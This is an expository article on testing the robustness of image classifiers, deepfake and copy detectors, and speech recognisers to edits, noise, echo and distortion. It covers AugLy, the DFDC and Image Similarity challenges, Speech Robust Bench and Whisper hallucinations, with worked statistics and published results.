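Suppose a tester wants to know how an image classifier handles pictures from social media. She runs the classifier on 250 labelled photographs and notes which ones it gets right. She then chooses some edits and looks at a few edited pictures to check that people can still name the object. For each edit, she makes one copy of every photograph. She saves all the copies in the same format as the originals, because saving only the edited pictures as JPEGs would add compression damage to every edit. Then she runs the classifier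 again on the copies.

Invented results for three edits might look like this:

| Edit | Correct out of 250 | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 225 | – | – | – |
| Emoji | 220 | 7 | 2 | −2 points |
| Screenshot | 200 | 30 | 5 | −10 points |
| Blur | 180 | 47 | 2 | −18 points |

The tester needs the two middle columns, which are easy to leave out, to work out how precise the result is. If she also varies the strength of each edit, she can group the results by the recorded intensity and see where accuracy begins to fall. She should do this separately for each type of edit.

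### The 2022 evaluation

Papakipos and Bitton tested three ImageNet classifiers, VGG16, ResNet-152 and the newer EfficientNet-L2, on edited pictures. They took 250 pictures from the ImageNet validation set and 250 from ImageNet V2, a later test set that developers are less likely to have tuned their models to. They made the edits very noticeable but kept the content recognisable to people.

AugLy reports the change in top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. This measure is lenient, because if an emoji pushes the right label, "bicycle", from first place to fourth, top-5 accuracy stays the same.

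VGG16 and ResNet-152 lost accuracy on every kind of edit. EfficientNet-L2 was much more robust, except to blur and random noise. Papakipos and Bitton link this pattern to the edits used in each model's training. VGG16 had trained on crops, mirror images and colour changes, and ResNet-152 on much the same edits plus changes of scale. EfficientNet-L2 had trained on a far wider range, including rotation, shearing and blacked-out rectangles, which resemble overlays. None of the three had trained on blur, noise or pixelation.

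The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. EfficientNet-L2 is also a much larger network, and its training method, Noisy Student, used a huge number of unlabelled pictures. Either difference could have made it more robust. The weakness to blur and noise is better evidence for the explanation, because a larger network or more data should have helped there too. But blur and noise may have removed more information at the settings used. A proper test would train the same network with and without the extra edits.

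The results on ImageNet V2 were similar, so the pattern probably doesn't come from tuning to the validation set. They also make it somewhat less likely that the pattern is due to chance, which is a concern with so few pictures.

### How precise 250 pictures can be

If a model's true accuracy is *p* and a tester draws *n* pictures at random, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

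At 90% accuracy and 250 pictures, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 250), or about 1.9 percentage points. The usual 95% range is roughly two standard errors either way, so a measured 90% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 86% to 94%. With all 50,000 validation pictures, the standard error would be 0.13 points.

The change in accuracy needs a different calculation. If the clean and edited pictures were two separate random samples, the errors of both would add to the uncertainty. In the invented example, the emoji's two-point drop would then have a standard error of 2.8 points. But the tester used the same 250 photographs twice. A photograph that is hard when clean is usually hard with an emoji on it as well, and this shared difficulty cancels out when she subtracts. Only the photographs whose result changed contribute to the difference. If *b* of them went from right to wrong and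 *c* from wrong to right, the standard error of the change is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{change}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For the emoji, *b* is 7 and *c* is 2, so the standard error is 1.2 points, less than half the standard error for separate samples. A two-point drop could still be chance. For the screenshot, the standard error is 2.3 points, so the ten-point drop is clearly real.

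Papakipos and Bitton tested the same pictures clean and edited, so the 1.9 points overstate the uncertainty for small changes. Their charts are reliable for large drops, but not for ranking edits with similar drops. When dozens of edits are tested, the worst one probably looks somewhat worse than it is by chance. Anyone who repeats the test should publish *b* and *c* for each edit, or the individual predictions.

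### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

A deepfake is a video in which a neural network has replaced one person's face with another's. In 2020, Facebook ran a public competition for software that detects deepfakes. Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues built the competition's data from recordings of paid actors, as they describe in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020). The 119,154 training clips had no added edits, but about 79% of the 10,000 clips in the final test had at least one.

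The organisers applied "augmenters", such as blur, rotation, noise and lower resolution, to about 70% of videos, and "distractors", such as moving text, shapes and pasted faces, to about 30%. If the two choices were independent, 21% of videos would get neither, which matches the 79% that were edited. An earlier edition, *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (2019), had already degraded two of every three test clips in ways that approximate real online video.

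The organisers set a trap with one distractor by adding the logos of YouTube deepfake channels only to harmless videos. A detector that had learnt to associate those logos with deepfakes would raise false alarms, which would suggest that its developers had broken the rules by training it on YouTube videos.

The scores were log losses, which penalize confident wrong answers most heavily. Lower is better, and a detector that always gives a 50% probability of a fake scores 0.69. Noise and pasted faces were among the hardest edits, while mirroring, blur and rotation were among the easiest. Dolhansky and colleagues suggest that the easy ones were easy because developers commonly use them in training. This fits the explanation that Papakipos and Bitton gave for their three classifiers, which had not trained on blur and did poorly on it.

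Surprisingly, a flower crown filter, which covers only part of the forehead, was the hardest distractor, while a dog mask filter, which covers the nose and mouth, was one of the easier ones. However, *FakeOut* (2022) reports that its later detector performed poorly on the 215 dog-mask videos in the test set and scored better without them. How hard an edit is therefore depends partly on the detector, and an average over many competitors may not predict how a new one behaves.

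*FakeOut* argues that the dog-mask videos should not be in the test, since many are labelled "real" despite heavy processing. The label is correct under the challenge's definition, because nobody had swapped the face. Removing a category after seeing one's own model do badly on it also inflates the score. It is better to keep the videos and report the results on them separately, because a platform whose users post dog-filter videos needs to know about this weakness.

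Papakipos and Bitton write that AugLy's edits influenced which teams finished in the top five. This is believable because the scores were so close that almost any change to the test could have reordered them. First place had a log loss of 0.4279, second place 0.4284 and fifth place 0.4371. AugLy's public release came a year after the competition, so the organisers must have used an earlier, internal version.

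### The Image Similarity Challenge

The 2021 Image Similarity Challenge tested copy detection. Douze and colleagues assembled a million reference pictures and, for each phase of the competition, 50,000 query pictures. In each set of queries, 10,000 were edited copies of a reference picture. The other 40,000 were distractors with no match, because most uploads to a real platform have no match.

Entrants submitted pairs of pictures that they believed to match, each with a confidence value. The organisers sorted all pairs by confidence and calculated the micro average precision:

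$$\mu\mathrm{AP}=\sum_{i}p(i)\,\Delta r(i)$$

Here *p*(*i*) is the precision, the share of the first *i* pairs that are real matches. Δ*r*(*i*) is the increase in recall, the share of all copies found, when pair *i* is added to the list. A perfect system scores 1. Confident false matches lower the score the most because they appear near the top of the list.

Douze and colleagues show why false matches matter so much. Suppose a system finds 6,000 of the 10,000 copies and reports 1,500 false matches, so its precision is 80%. With ten times as many reference pictures and no new copies to find, it would report about 15,000 false matches, and its precision would fall to about 29%.

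About 60% of the edited pictures came from AugLy. The organisers based the mix and strength of the edits roughly on what Facebook sees in practice, but made difficult edits more common. They adjusted the difficulty until existing methods scored between 10% and 40%. The edits therefore reflect everyday use better than ImageNet-C's list does, but the scores don't estimate accuracy on ordinary uploads, most of which are much easier.

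Entrants soon did far better than the organisers had expected, partly by studying the test, and some scored above 90% on the development pictures. In *Contrastive Learning with Large Memory Bank and Negative Embedding Subtraction* (2021), Shuhei Yokoo, one of the leading entrants, describes choosing his training edits based on how the organisers had built the dataset. The final phase then had stronger edits, longer chains of edits and some new operations, such as vertical flips and a filter that turns the picture into toy bricks. Some entries did well overall but struggled with one operation. VisionForce, the top-ranked entry for unrestricted matching, was weak on vertical flips, probably because its developers had not trained it on them.

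*Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hardest edits were severe crops and pasting the original into an unrelated picture. VisionForce still found the original about half the time when only 6% to 12% of its area remained, and about 80% of the time when the original covered less than a fifth of another picture.

They also found that each additional edit did more damage than the one before. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best and worst of the leading methods differed by less than 0.05 on lightly edited pictures and by more than 0.2 on heavily edited ones. A test that applies one edit at a time, like the 2022 evaluation, may therefore show two models as equally robust when one would fail much sooner on a cropped, captioned screenshot.

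The same finding is a reason to be cautious about the challenge's ranking of edits. Only 132 of the query pictures had a single edit, so Papakipos and colleagues estimated a fixed penalty for each operation and assumed that penalties add up. They call this model very rough, and it leaves out the interaction they found. It is good enough to separate pasting into another picture from mild rotation, but not to rank operations with similar penalties.

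### Automatic edits and edits made by hand

Eleven people made the remaining 40% of the edited pictures, using the image program GIMP. They were told to use two to five tools on each picture, vary them as much as possible and keep the source recognisable to themselves. An edit took about three minutes. In the final phase, some editors also displayed or printed a picture and photographed it, which adds glare, blur and a skewed frame that are hard to imitate in software.

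The final test had 4,040 handmade copies and 5,960 automatic ones. Papakipos and colleagues found that the handmade copies were generally easier for the submitted systems to match. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who tests only with AugLy, since automatic edits at these settings did not overstate how well the systems would handle human edits.

We can't conclude from this that handmade edits are easier in general, because the two groups used different source pictures and the organisers deliberately made the automatic edits hard. The results also depended on who did the editing. One editor produced much more difficult pictures than another, mainly because the second avoided pasting the source into other images with strong distortion. A different group of editors could have reversed the result. A better comparison would have people and software edit the same pictures, with the same limit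 on how much of the original they may hide.

*Active Image Indexing* (2022) used AugLy to rebuild the challenge's queries from the same source pictures. Its method alters a picture before anyone edits it, so it could not be tested on the published queries, which were already edited. The rebuilt queries leave out the handmade edits, so the results are only evidence about automatic ones.

### Whether AugLy generates attacks

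Papakipos and Bitton describe AugLy as well suited to "systematically generating adversarial attacks". In the abstract of the 2022 workshop version of their paper, they go further and present the evaluation of the three classifiers as confirmation that training on edited data improves robustness against adversarial attacks.

The evaluation doesn't support that. The edits resemble what an evasive user might do, but they are corruptions, because the researchers didn't search for the version of each edit that would harm each model most. The introduction to the workshop version makes a narrower claim, that models trained on certain edits perform better on similar ones. The results fit that claim, subject to the reservations about size and training data.

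The Image Similarity Challenge shows the difference, because its organisers built real attacks separately from the AugLy edits. They started with a picture *x* and looked for an altered picture *y* that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=w\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2-(1-w)\,\lVert f(x)-f(T(y))\rVert^2$$

The function *f* is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, which copy detectors compare to find matches. The first term keeps *y* close to the original, and the second pushes *y*'s numbers away from the original's. *T* is a random edit, different at each of the 100 steps, so that the attack still works if someone crops or compresses the picture later. The weight *w* was ½.

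The organisers did not have the entrants' models, so they attacked networks that the entrants might be using. They tried the attack on three existing copy detectors (Multigrain, HOW and SSCD), with these results:

| Network used to build the attack | Visibility of the change | Multigrain | HOW | SSCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.812 |
| ResNet-50 | stronger | 0.120 | 0.270 | 0.779 |
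| ResNet-50 | faint | 0.329 | 0.431 | 0.802 |
| VGG16 | faint | 0.363 | 0.446 | 0.804 |
| SSCD | faint | 0.447 | 0.466 | 0.719 |

The scores are micro average precision. A trained observer can notice the faint changes, which hide nothing in the picture but still lowered Multigrain's score by about 40%. SSCD's score fell most when the attack used SSCD itself.

In the competition, the attacks did little harm compared with the other edits. Papakipos and colleagues suggest that the attacks targeted the wrong networks or that entrants' combinations of several models resisted them. They also write that the attack works only on the model it was built on. The earlier results contradict this, since an attack built on VGG16 reduced the score of Multigrain, a ResNet-50, from 0.563 to 0.363. It is more accurate to say that the attack often works on other models, but unreliably.

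AugLy could be part of an attack if someone added a search that tried every edit at several strengths on each picture. Users can search by hand, and they learn at once whether the platform has blocked an upload, as Douze and colleagues point out. If each edit had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a user with ten tries would have a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Real tries aren't independent, so the true figure would probably be between 5% and 40%.

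### Choosing between AugLy and other libraries

Most data augmentation libraries are designed to produce training data. In 2022, Papakipos and Bitton compared AugLy with several of them, including Albumentations and torchvision for images, and audiomentations and torchaudio for sound.

| Library | Type of data | Main purpose | Operations in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugLy | image, audio, video, text | testing robustness, with edits seen online | 34 image, 20 audio |
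| Albumentations | image | training | 54 |
| torchvision | image | training | 28 |
| audiomentations | audio | training | 25 |
| torchaudio | audio | training, with optional use of graphics processors | 58 |

AugLy was often the slowest. These are some of the times that Papakipos and Bitton measured, in seconds per operation:

| Operation | AugLy | torchvision or torchaudio | Albumentations or audiomentations |
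|---|---|---|---|
| Image blur | 0.097 | 0.143 | 0.005 |
| Perspective change | 0.333 | 0.076 | 0.013 |
| Image rotation | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.028 |
| Pitch shift | 1.238 | 0.372 | 0.651 |
| Time stretch | 0.415 | 0.053 | 0.121 |
| High-pass filter | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.413 |

Papakipos and Bitton write that Albumentations was consistently the fastest image library, although it was the slowest at rotation. They kept AugLy's slower image software because it works easily with torchvision and makes the code more readable. Speed hardly matters for a test on 250 pictures, but blurring all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures would take about 80 minutes with AugLy and about four with Albumentations. Speed still matters less for testing than for training, because a tester can make the files once and reuse them, while training usually needs fresh edits continually.

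In 2022, Papakipos and Bitton wrote that none of the rival image libraries had overlays. Albumentations now has *OverlayElements*, which pastes stickers, logos and other pictures onto an image, and one of its worked examples shows how to add text. AugLy still has the advantage of supplying ready-made emojis, fonts and screenshot templates, and of handling sound and video as well as images.

AugLy's code has the permissive MIT licence, and its emojis and fonts have separate open licences. The project seems to be maintained slowly rather than abandoned. The release on PyPI is version 1.0.0, and Ecosyste.ms recorded 26 open issues and a last code change in February 2025. An unofficial mirror of GitHub lists an update to the repository in May 2026, but this is weaker evidence and doesn't show what changed.

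The original Albumentations also has an MIT licence, but according to Ecosyste.ms its developers no longer maintain it. They now work on a successor, AlbumentationsX, and published Albumentations' *Release 2.4.6* (2026) in September. Companies should read the successor's licence before switching, since its terms may differ. Testers should publish their library's version number and every setting with their scores, because a later release may make the same edit slightly differently.

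## Testing speech recognisers with noise, echo and distortion

A speech test compares a recogniser's word error rate (WER) on clean recordings with its WER on copies damaged by software. The tester has to decide how to measure the damage, because two tests labelled "10 dB" can contain quite different amounts of noise.

### Adding noise at a chosen level

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, one for each instant. Let *x* be the speech and *n* the noise, each with *T* numbers. The power of the speech is the average of its squared values, and its root mean square (RMS) is the square root of that:

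$$P_x=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}x(t)^2,\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{P_x}$$

The tester multiplies the noise by a factor *g* and adds it to the speech, which gives *y* = *x* + *gn*. Multiplying the noise by *g* multiplies its power by *g*², so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels is

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_x}{g^2P_n}$$

Solving for *g* gives the scaling factor:

$$g=\sqrt{\frac{P_x}{P_n\,10^{\mathrm{SNR}/10}}}=\frac{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}{\mathrm{RMS}(n)}\,10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}$$

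At 10 dB, the last term is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316. This is the ratio of the noise's amplitude to the speech's, and it gives the noise one tenth of the speech's power. If the speech has an RMS of 0.10 and a café recording has an RMS of 0.05, the recording is multiplied by (0.10 / 0.05) × 0.316, or about 0.63. This lowers its RMS to about 0.032 and its power to about 0.001, compared with 0.01 for the speech.

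Some papers give the amplitude ratio instead of decibels. *MedSonor* (2026), which tests models that answer medical questions from audio, uses ratios of 0.2 and 0.6, which are 14.0 and 4.4 dB by the same formula.

A recording's signal-to-noise ratio depends on whether pauses are counted. If half of the recording is silence, its average power is half the power of the speech itself, so a ratio of 10 dB over the whole file is 13 dB while the person is talking. *MedSonor* measures over the whole input, whereas *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026), which tests recognisers at a distance from the speaker, counts only the stretches that contain speech. Testers should say which method they used.

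Adding noise makes a recording louder. If the combined signal exceeds the largest value the file can store, its peaks are cut off, and the test measures the effects of both the noise and the lost peaks. Saini and colleagues limit the peaks to prevent this. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* rescales each damaged clip to its original loudness and keeps its original length, so changes in loudness or length can't explain a change in the transcript.

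The type of noise matters as well as its level. White noise is a steady hiss, while babble is the blurred sound of many people talking. *TELEVAL* (2025), a Chinese test of spoken language models, treats one or a few background speakers separately from babble, because their words are intelligible and a recogniser may transcribe the wrong person.

### Adding a room

Indoors, a microphone picks up the voice directly and then again as reflections from the walls. A room impulse response, *h*, is what the microphone would record if someone made a single very short click: the click itself, followed by fainter and fainter copies. A recording of speech can be treated as a rapid series of clicks of different heights. Adding up the room's response to each of them gives the speech as it would sound in that room:

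$$y(t)=\sum_{k}h(k)\,x(t-k)$$

This is convolution, the same operation that blurs pictures in ImageNet-C, applied along time. If *h* is 1 at no delay, 0.5 at a quarter of a second and 0 everywhere else, every word repeats a quarter of a second later at half its amplitude. A real room has so many reflections that they merge into a fading tail. The usual measure of severity is the reverberation time, RT60, the time the sound takes to fall by 60 dB, or to a millionth of its power.

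Difficulty depends on the speaker's distance from the microphone as well as on reverberation time, because a nearby voice drowns out the reflections. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests distance separately, keeping the simulated room the same and moving the speaker from 4 to 8 and then 16 metres away.

To combine echo and noise realistically, each source needs its own impulse response, since the speaker and the coffee machine stand in different places. Saini and colleagues use

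$$y=h_s*s+\sum_{k}h_k*n_k+d$$

where *s* is the speech, the *n*ₖ are one or two noise sources, *d* is the microphone's own hiss and the asterisk stands for convolution. The room makes some sources louder than others, so a ratio chosen beforehand no longer holds at the microphone. Saini and colleagues measure the SNR after mixing and then sort the results into low (−2 to 6 dB), middle (8 to 12 dB) and high (14 dB or more). They discard mixtures that fall between the bands.

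### Distortion by equipment

Microphones and telephone lines also degrade speech. Tay and colleagues imitate an overloaded microphone by flattening the top 40% of amplitude values. For telephone speech, they reduce the recording to 8,000 samples per second, which removes everything above 4 kHz, and pass it through a mobile or landline compression format. *TELEVAL* also simulates lost data packets. *TeleASR-Amharic* (2026) tests Amharic speech recognisers under telephone conditions that include brief dropouts and hum from power lines.

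### Scoring the transcripts

Before counting errors, testers remove differences that don't count as mistakes, such as capital letters and punctuation. They then choose how to average the errors across recordings. Shah and colleagues, whose *Speech Robust Bench* is the broadest of these suites, divide the total number of errors by the total number of words. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, calculate an error rate for each recording and average the rates. Suppose a recogniser gets a 19-word sentence right but turns the one-word answer "no" into "you know", an error Sayed and colleagues observed. The first method gives an error rate of 10% (two errors in 20 words), while the second gives 100% (the average of 0% and 200%). For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, Tay and colleagues count characters instead of words.

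### Real noise and simulated noise

Shared tests of noisy speech date back to at least 2000, when Hirsch and Pearce introduced Aurora. Shah and colleagues say that a 2002 test from the Aurora working group has varied perturbations, but they consider its speech too simple for modern recognisers.

The CHiME challenges use speech recorded in real places. According to the survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), their recordings from cafés and homes did much to drive research on noise. CHiME-5 (2018) and CHiME-6 (2020) used recordings of dinner parties where several people talk at once. MUSAN, which Snyder, Chen and Povey released in 2015, is a collection of audio rather than a test. Developers and testers can mix its 108.5 hours of music, speech and noise into clean recordings.

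In real recordings, people interrupt each other, hesitate, turn away from the microphone and raise their voices when the room gets loud. Mixing noise into clean speech leaves this out. A recogniser that does well on recordings of a real dinner party has handled all of these conditions together. If it does badly, the tester can't tell whether noise, distance or overlapping talk was the cause. In a simulated test, the tester can change one condition and keep the speaker and the words the same.

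In *SCENEBench* (2026), audio language models, which take sound and text and answer in text, identified the background sound in 45.0% of clips that people had recorded but only 13.6% of synthetic ones. In many of the real clips, the sound didn't run under all of the speech, so it was easier to pick out. This explanation is plausible, though there were only 20 real clips per model, and it points to a common flaw in simulated tests, which often play noise throughout the speech even though real noise comes and goes.

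Saini and colleagues compared simulation and measurement more directly, by combining the same speech with 44 impulse responses measured in an office and with simulated versions of them. The 15 leading recognisers had an average WER of 29.0% with the measured responses and 27.7% with the simulated ones. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.7 to 1.9 points, so the simulated office was slightly too easy, although Saini and colleagues describe the difference as roughly centred on zero. For some fragile recognisers the gap reached 12.7 points. The test covered only one office, and most of the researchers work for Treble Technologies, which makes the simulator. The result supports using simulated rooms to compare good recognisers, but less so to predict how badly a weak one will fail.

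A third approach uses the noise already present in recordings instead of adding more. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), on a recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, uses software to estimate that noise and groups the recordings by level. Errors rose in the noisiest groups and hardly changed across the others. The noise is real and the method takes little effort, but the noisiest recordings may also come from worse microphones or less careful speakers, which could explain some of the extra errors.

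### How Speech Robust Bench works

Shah and colleagues organise their 114 scenarios in six categories:

- Clean speech comes from English audiobooks (LibriSpeech), TED talks (TEDLIUM) and Spanish audiobooks.
- Social gatherings are real dinner parties from CHiME-6 and meetings from a collection called AMI, each recorded with both lapel and room microphones.
- Speech variations are accented speech from volunteers and computer-generated voices.
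- Environmental effects are background noise, echo and room reverberation.
- Digital augmentations include filters, white noise and effects such as changes of speed and pitch.
- Adversarial attacks are the only category that depends on the recogniser under test.

The noise comes from four collections of real sounds, including MUSAN. A noise clip that is too long gets cut, and one that is too short repeats. Most effects have four severities:

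| Perturbation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, music or other voices (SNR) | 30 dB | 20 dB | 10 dB | 0 dB |
| Simulated room (RT60) | 0.27 s | 0.58 s | 0.99 s | 1.33 s |
| Echo (delay) | 0.125 s | 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 1 s |
| Faster speech | 1.25× | 1.5× | 1.75× | 2× |
| Slower speech | 0.875× | 0.75× | 0.625× | 0.5× |
| Higher pitch (octaves) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Resampling (share of the original rate) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

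These values come from the paper's appendix, but its main text gives the environmental noise levels as 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB. The difference matters because noise at 40 dB has only a ten-thousandth of the power of noise at 0 dB. It is worth measuring the noise in the released files before comparing results with the published ones.

The strongest settings are severe. For example, resampling a recording to an eighth of the usual 16,000 values per second removes everything above 1 kHz, including most of the energy in consonants, which lies between 2 and 8 kHz. Shah and colleagues estimate the damage with software rather than listeners, so it isn't clear how well people would understand these recordings.

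Shah and colleagues define WER degradation (WERD) as the word error rate (WER) on damaged speech minus the WER on clean speech. For artificial damage, they measure both rates on the same sentences. For dinner-party recordings and accented speech, which have no clean version, they subtract the WER on audiobooks instead. The result then also includes the difference between dinner-table conversation and reading aloud.

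### Normalising by speech quality

Scenarios differ in difficulty. ImageNet-C's score allows for this by dividing by AlexNet's errors, whereas Shah and colleagues divide by an estimate, *Q*, of how much the speech quality has fallen:

$$\mathrm{NWERD}_s=\frac{\mathrm{WERD}_s}{Q_s}$$

Two programs, DNSMOS and PESQ, predict how people would rate sound quality. Shah and colleagues reverse the sign of the scores so that worse sound gets a higher number, rescale them to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25, and average the two where both exist. They use the result to give more weight to errors on speech that sounds good.

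The idea is reasonable, but the result depends on the choice of 50 as the mean score, because this scale has no natural zero, unlike AlexNet's error rate. Accented speech has a score of 31.6 and the strongest white noise 100.9, so an error on accented speech counts 3.2 times as much as one under that noise. If the mean were 100, the scores would be 81.6 and 150.9, and the error would count only 1.8 times as much.

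The two programs also give very different scores for some kinds of damage. DNSMOS rates computer-generated speech as barely degraded (15.7), while PESQ rates it as badly degraded (83.4). The scores for slightly slowed speech differ in the same way (17.6 and 85.7). PESQ compares a recording with the original, so it probably penalises any change in timing, even if the speech is clear. Comparing recognisers on one scenario at a time, using plain WERD, is safer.

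### What Speech Robust Bench found

These are some of the English results. All are normalised degradation except the clean WER, and lower is better for both. Whisper is OpenAI's openly available recogniser, Parakeet and Canary come from Nvidia, and wav2vec 2.0 is an older type of model that learns mostly from speech without transcripts.

| Recogniser | Clean WER (%) | Background noise | White noise | Special effects | Rooms and echo | Accents | Gatherings, room microphone | Average |
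|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 11.2 | 40.9 | 13.0 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 11.8 | 11.6 | 48.3 | 15.0 |
| Whisper medium | 7.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 12.4 | 41.8 | 15.4 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 45.7 | 17.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 7.7 | 13.1 | 17.6 | 20.3 | 26.3 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 33.5 |
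| Whisper base | 9.6 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 22.5 | 17.9 | 30.1 | 63.9 | 33.6 |

The average also includes filters and similar processing, lapel-microphone recordings and computer-generated speech. Whisper large-v2 was the most robust on average, although it ranked tenth on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking that Canary then led. Canary was especially sensitive to echo, the acoustics of real rooms, and changes in speed and pitch. Whisper's developers had used no augmentation except SpecAugment, so Shah and colleagues infer, without having tested it, that its training data contained music, film soundtracks and many kinds of rooms.

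Whisper lost the least accuracy, but its transcripts were not always the best. On LibriSpeech, background noise raised Parakeet's WER by 2.6 points, from 1.6% to 4.2%, and Whisper large-v2's by 2.0 points, from 3.9% to 5.9%. (The appendix labels these increases as normalised, but they appear to be plain WERD, because one figure in the same table matches a plain WERD in the text.) Parakeet would therefore be the better choice for transcribing audiobooks with some background noise.

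Of the scenarios in the table, the gatherings were by far the hardest for every recogniser, though Whisper base did even worse on filters and similar processing, which the table leaves out. Distance from the microphone alone accounts for much of the difficulty. When room and lapel microphones recorded the same conversations, Whisper large-v2's error rate was 27 points higher with the room microphone on CHiME-6 and about 13 points higher on AMI.

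Larger models were generally more robust. This held within the Whisper, Parakeet and wav2vec 2.0 families, where the architecture and training data are similar, but not for HuBERT, which, like wav2vec 2.0, learns from unlabelled speech. The amount of training data seemed to matter little, but the evidence for this is weaker because the models with more data also differed in design and in the kind of data used.

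Multilingual recognisers were usually more robust in English than in Spanish. With background noise, Whisper large-v2 had a normalised degradation of 3.1 in English and 12.3 in Spanish. A single category, accented speech, dominated Canary's Spanish average. Its WER there rose by 205 points, a normalised degradation of 700, which made its average of 120.3 the worst of the six Spanish models. Without the accents, its average would be 23.7, the second best. A rise of 205 points also means that Canary inserted more words than the speakers had said, so the failure went beyond ordinary mishearing.

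Shah and colleagues compare the sexes by taking the base-2 logarithm of women's WER divided by men's, so a value of 1 means women's WER is twice men's. On average, recognisers did worse for women on the English and Spanish audiobooks and worse for men on TED talks, AMI and the volunteers' recordings. The test sets are small, with 40 speakers in LibriSpeech and 16 in TEDLIUM, six of them women, so a few people who are hard to understand could produce such differences. The measure also uses total WER, so a gap may already exist on clean speech and be unrelated to robustness.

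### Newer results

Whisper has lost the lead since Shah and colleagues published their results in 2024. In *AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation of audio language models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a WER of 3.9% on a robustness test called Robust Speech Bench. A pipeline of Whisper and GPT-4o came fifth of 17 with 5.3%. Dedicated recognisers paired with GPT-4o took three of the top five places, so general audio models had no clear advantage. An October 2024 preview of GPT-4o Audio had a WER of 82%. An error rate that high may mean the model did not follow the instruction to transcribe, so it should be reported with a score on clean speech.

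Saini and colleagues tested 24 publicly available recognisers in 2026. They recorded new sentences and keep the audio private so that nobody can train on it. The 15 leading systems had these word error rates:

| Condition | Average WER (%) | Best (%) | Worst (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the microphone, no noise | 4.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| In a room, 14 dB or more | 10.1 | 6.7 | 15.1 |
| In a room, 8 to 12 dB | 20.5 | 13.9 | 29.5 |
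| In a room, −2 to 6 dB | 41.3 | 28.4 | 57.0 |

The systems are nearly tied on clean speech, but at the lowest signal-to-noise ratio the worst makes twice as many errors as the best. Compressed versions of larger models fell furthest behind. The second row adds both a room and noise to the conditions in the first, so comparing the two rows can't show how much either contributes. Error rates rose another 1.3 to 2.7 points when the speaker moved around. Only 15 people read the sentences, and 13 of them were non-native speakers of English. The test excludes recognisers available only through a company's servers.

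Tay and colleagues tested seven systems, including commercial ones, in four languages and found that robustness in one language or condition didn't reliably carry over to others. Their most striking result came from inserting three or five short bursts of noise, at most two seconds in total, between stretches of speech, which left every word intact. The average error rose only from 4.1% to 6.7% on English read aloud, but from 19.9% to 87.6% on English conversation and from about 20% to around 140% on Japanese and Korean conversation. These are averages over seven systems, so one or two systems failing completely could account for much of the rise.

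Audio language models can look very robust when the task is easier than transcription. In *AudioJudge* (2025), GPT-4o-Audio compared spoken answers and could declare a tie. With white noise at 1 dB, 73% to 93% of its verdicts stayed the same, depending on the verdict. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025), two models kept their accuracy down to 0 dB of white noise and then declined sharply. Both results are consistent with the 41.3% WER at low SNR, because a model can often choose the right answer after missing many words, and steady white noise is a milder test than a noisy room.

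### Invented text

Because WER counts all word errors alike, an average can hide invented sentences. Suppose a recogniser transcribes 1,000 recordings of 20 words each and adds a made-up ten-word sentence to ten of the transcripts. The additions affect 1% of the transcripts but raise the WER by only half a percentage point.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech by people with and without the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of the inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused longer, as people with aphasia often do. An average over all speakers would hide this difference.

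Audio without speech needs a separate test, because WER divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) counted how often Whisper large-v3 produced any words for such audio. It did so for 40.3% of 301,317 clips. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" a tenth, probably because Whisper had trained on video subtitles.

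How often Whisper invented text depended heavily on clip length. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 sounds to fixed lengths, Whisper invented text for 52.1% of them at one second, 11.6% at ten seconds and 62.3% at thirty. Testing only ten-second clips would have made the problem look much smaller.

They also added sounds before or after 80 sentences that Whisper had transcribed correctly. Without any safeguard, the WER on one such set was 104.8%. SileroVAD, a program that finds the speech and discards the rest, reduced it to 8.0%. Deleting repetitions and known invented phrases as well reduced it to 6.5%. Silence led Whisper to invent text nearly as often as other sounds did, so mistaking noise for words is not the only cause.

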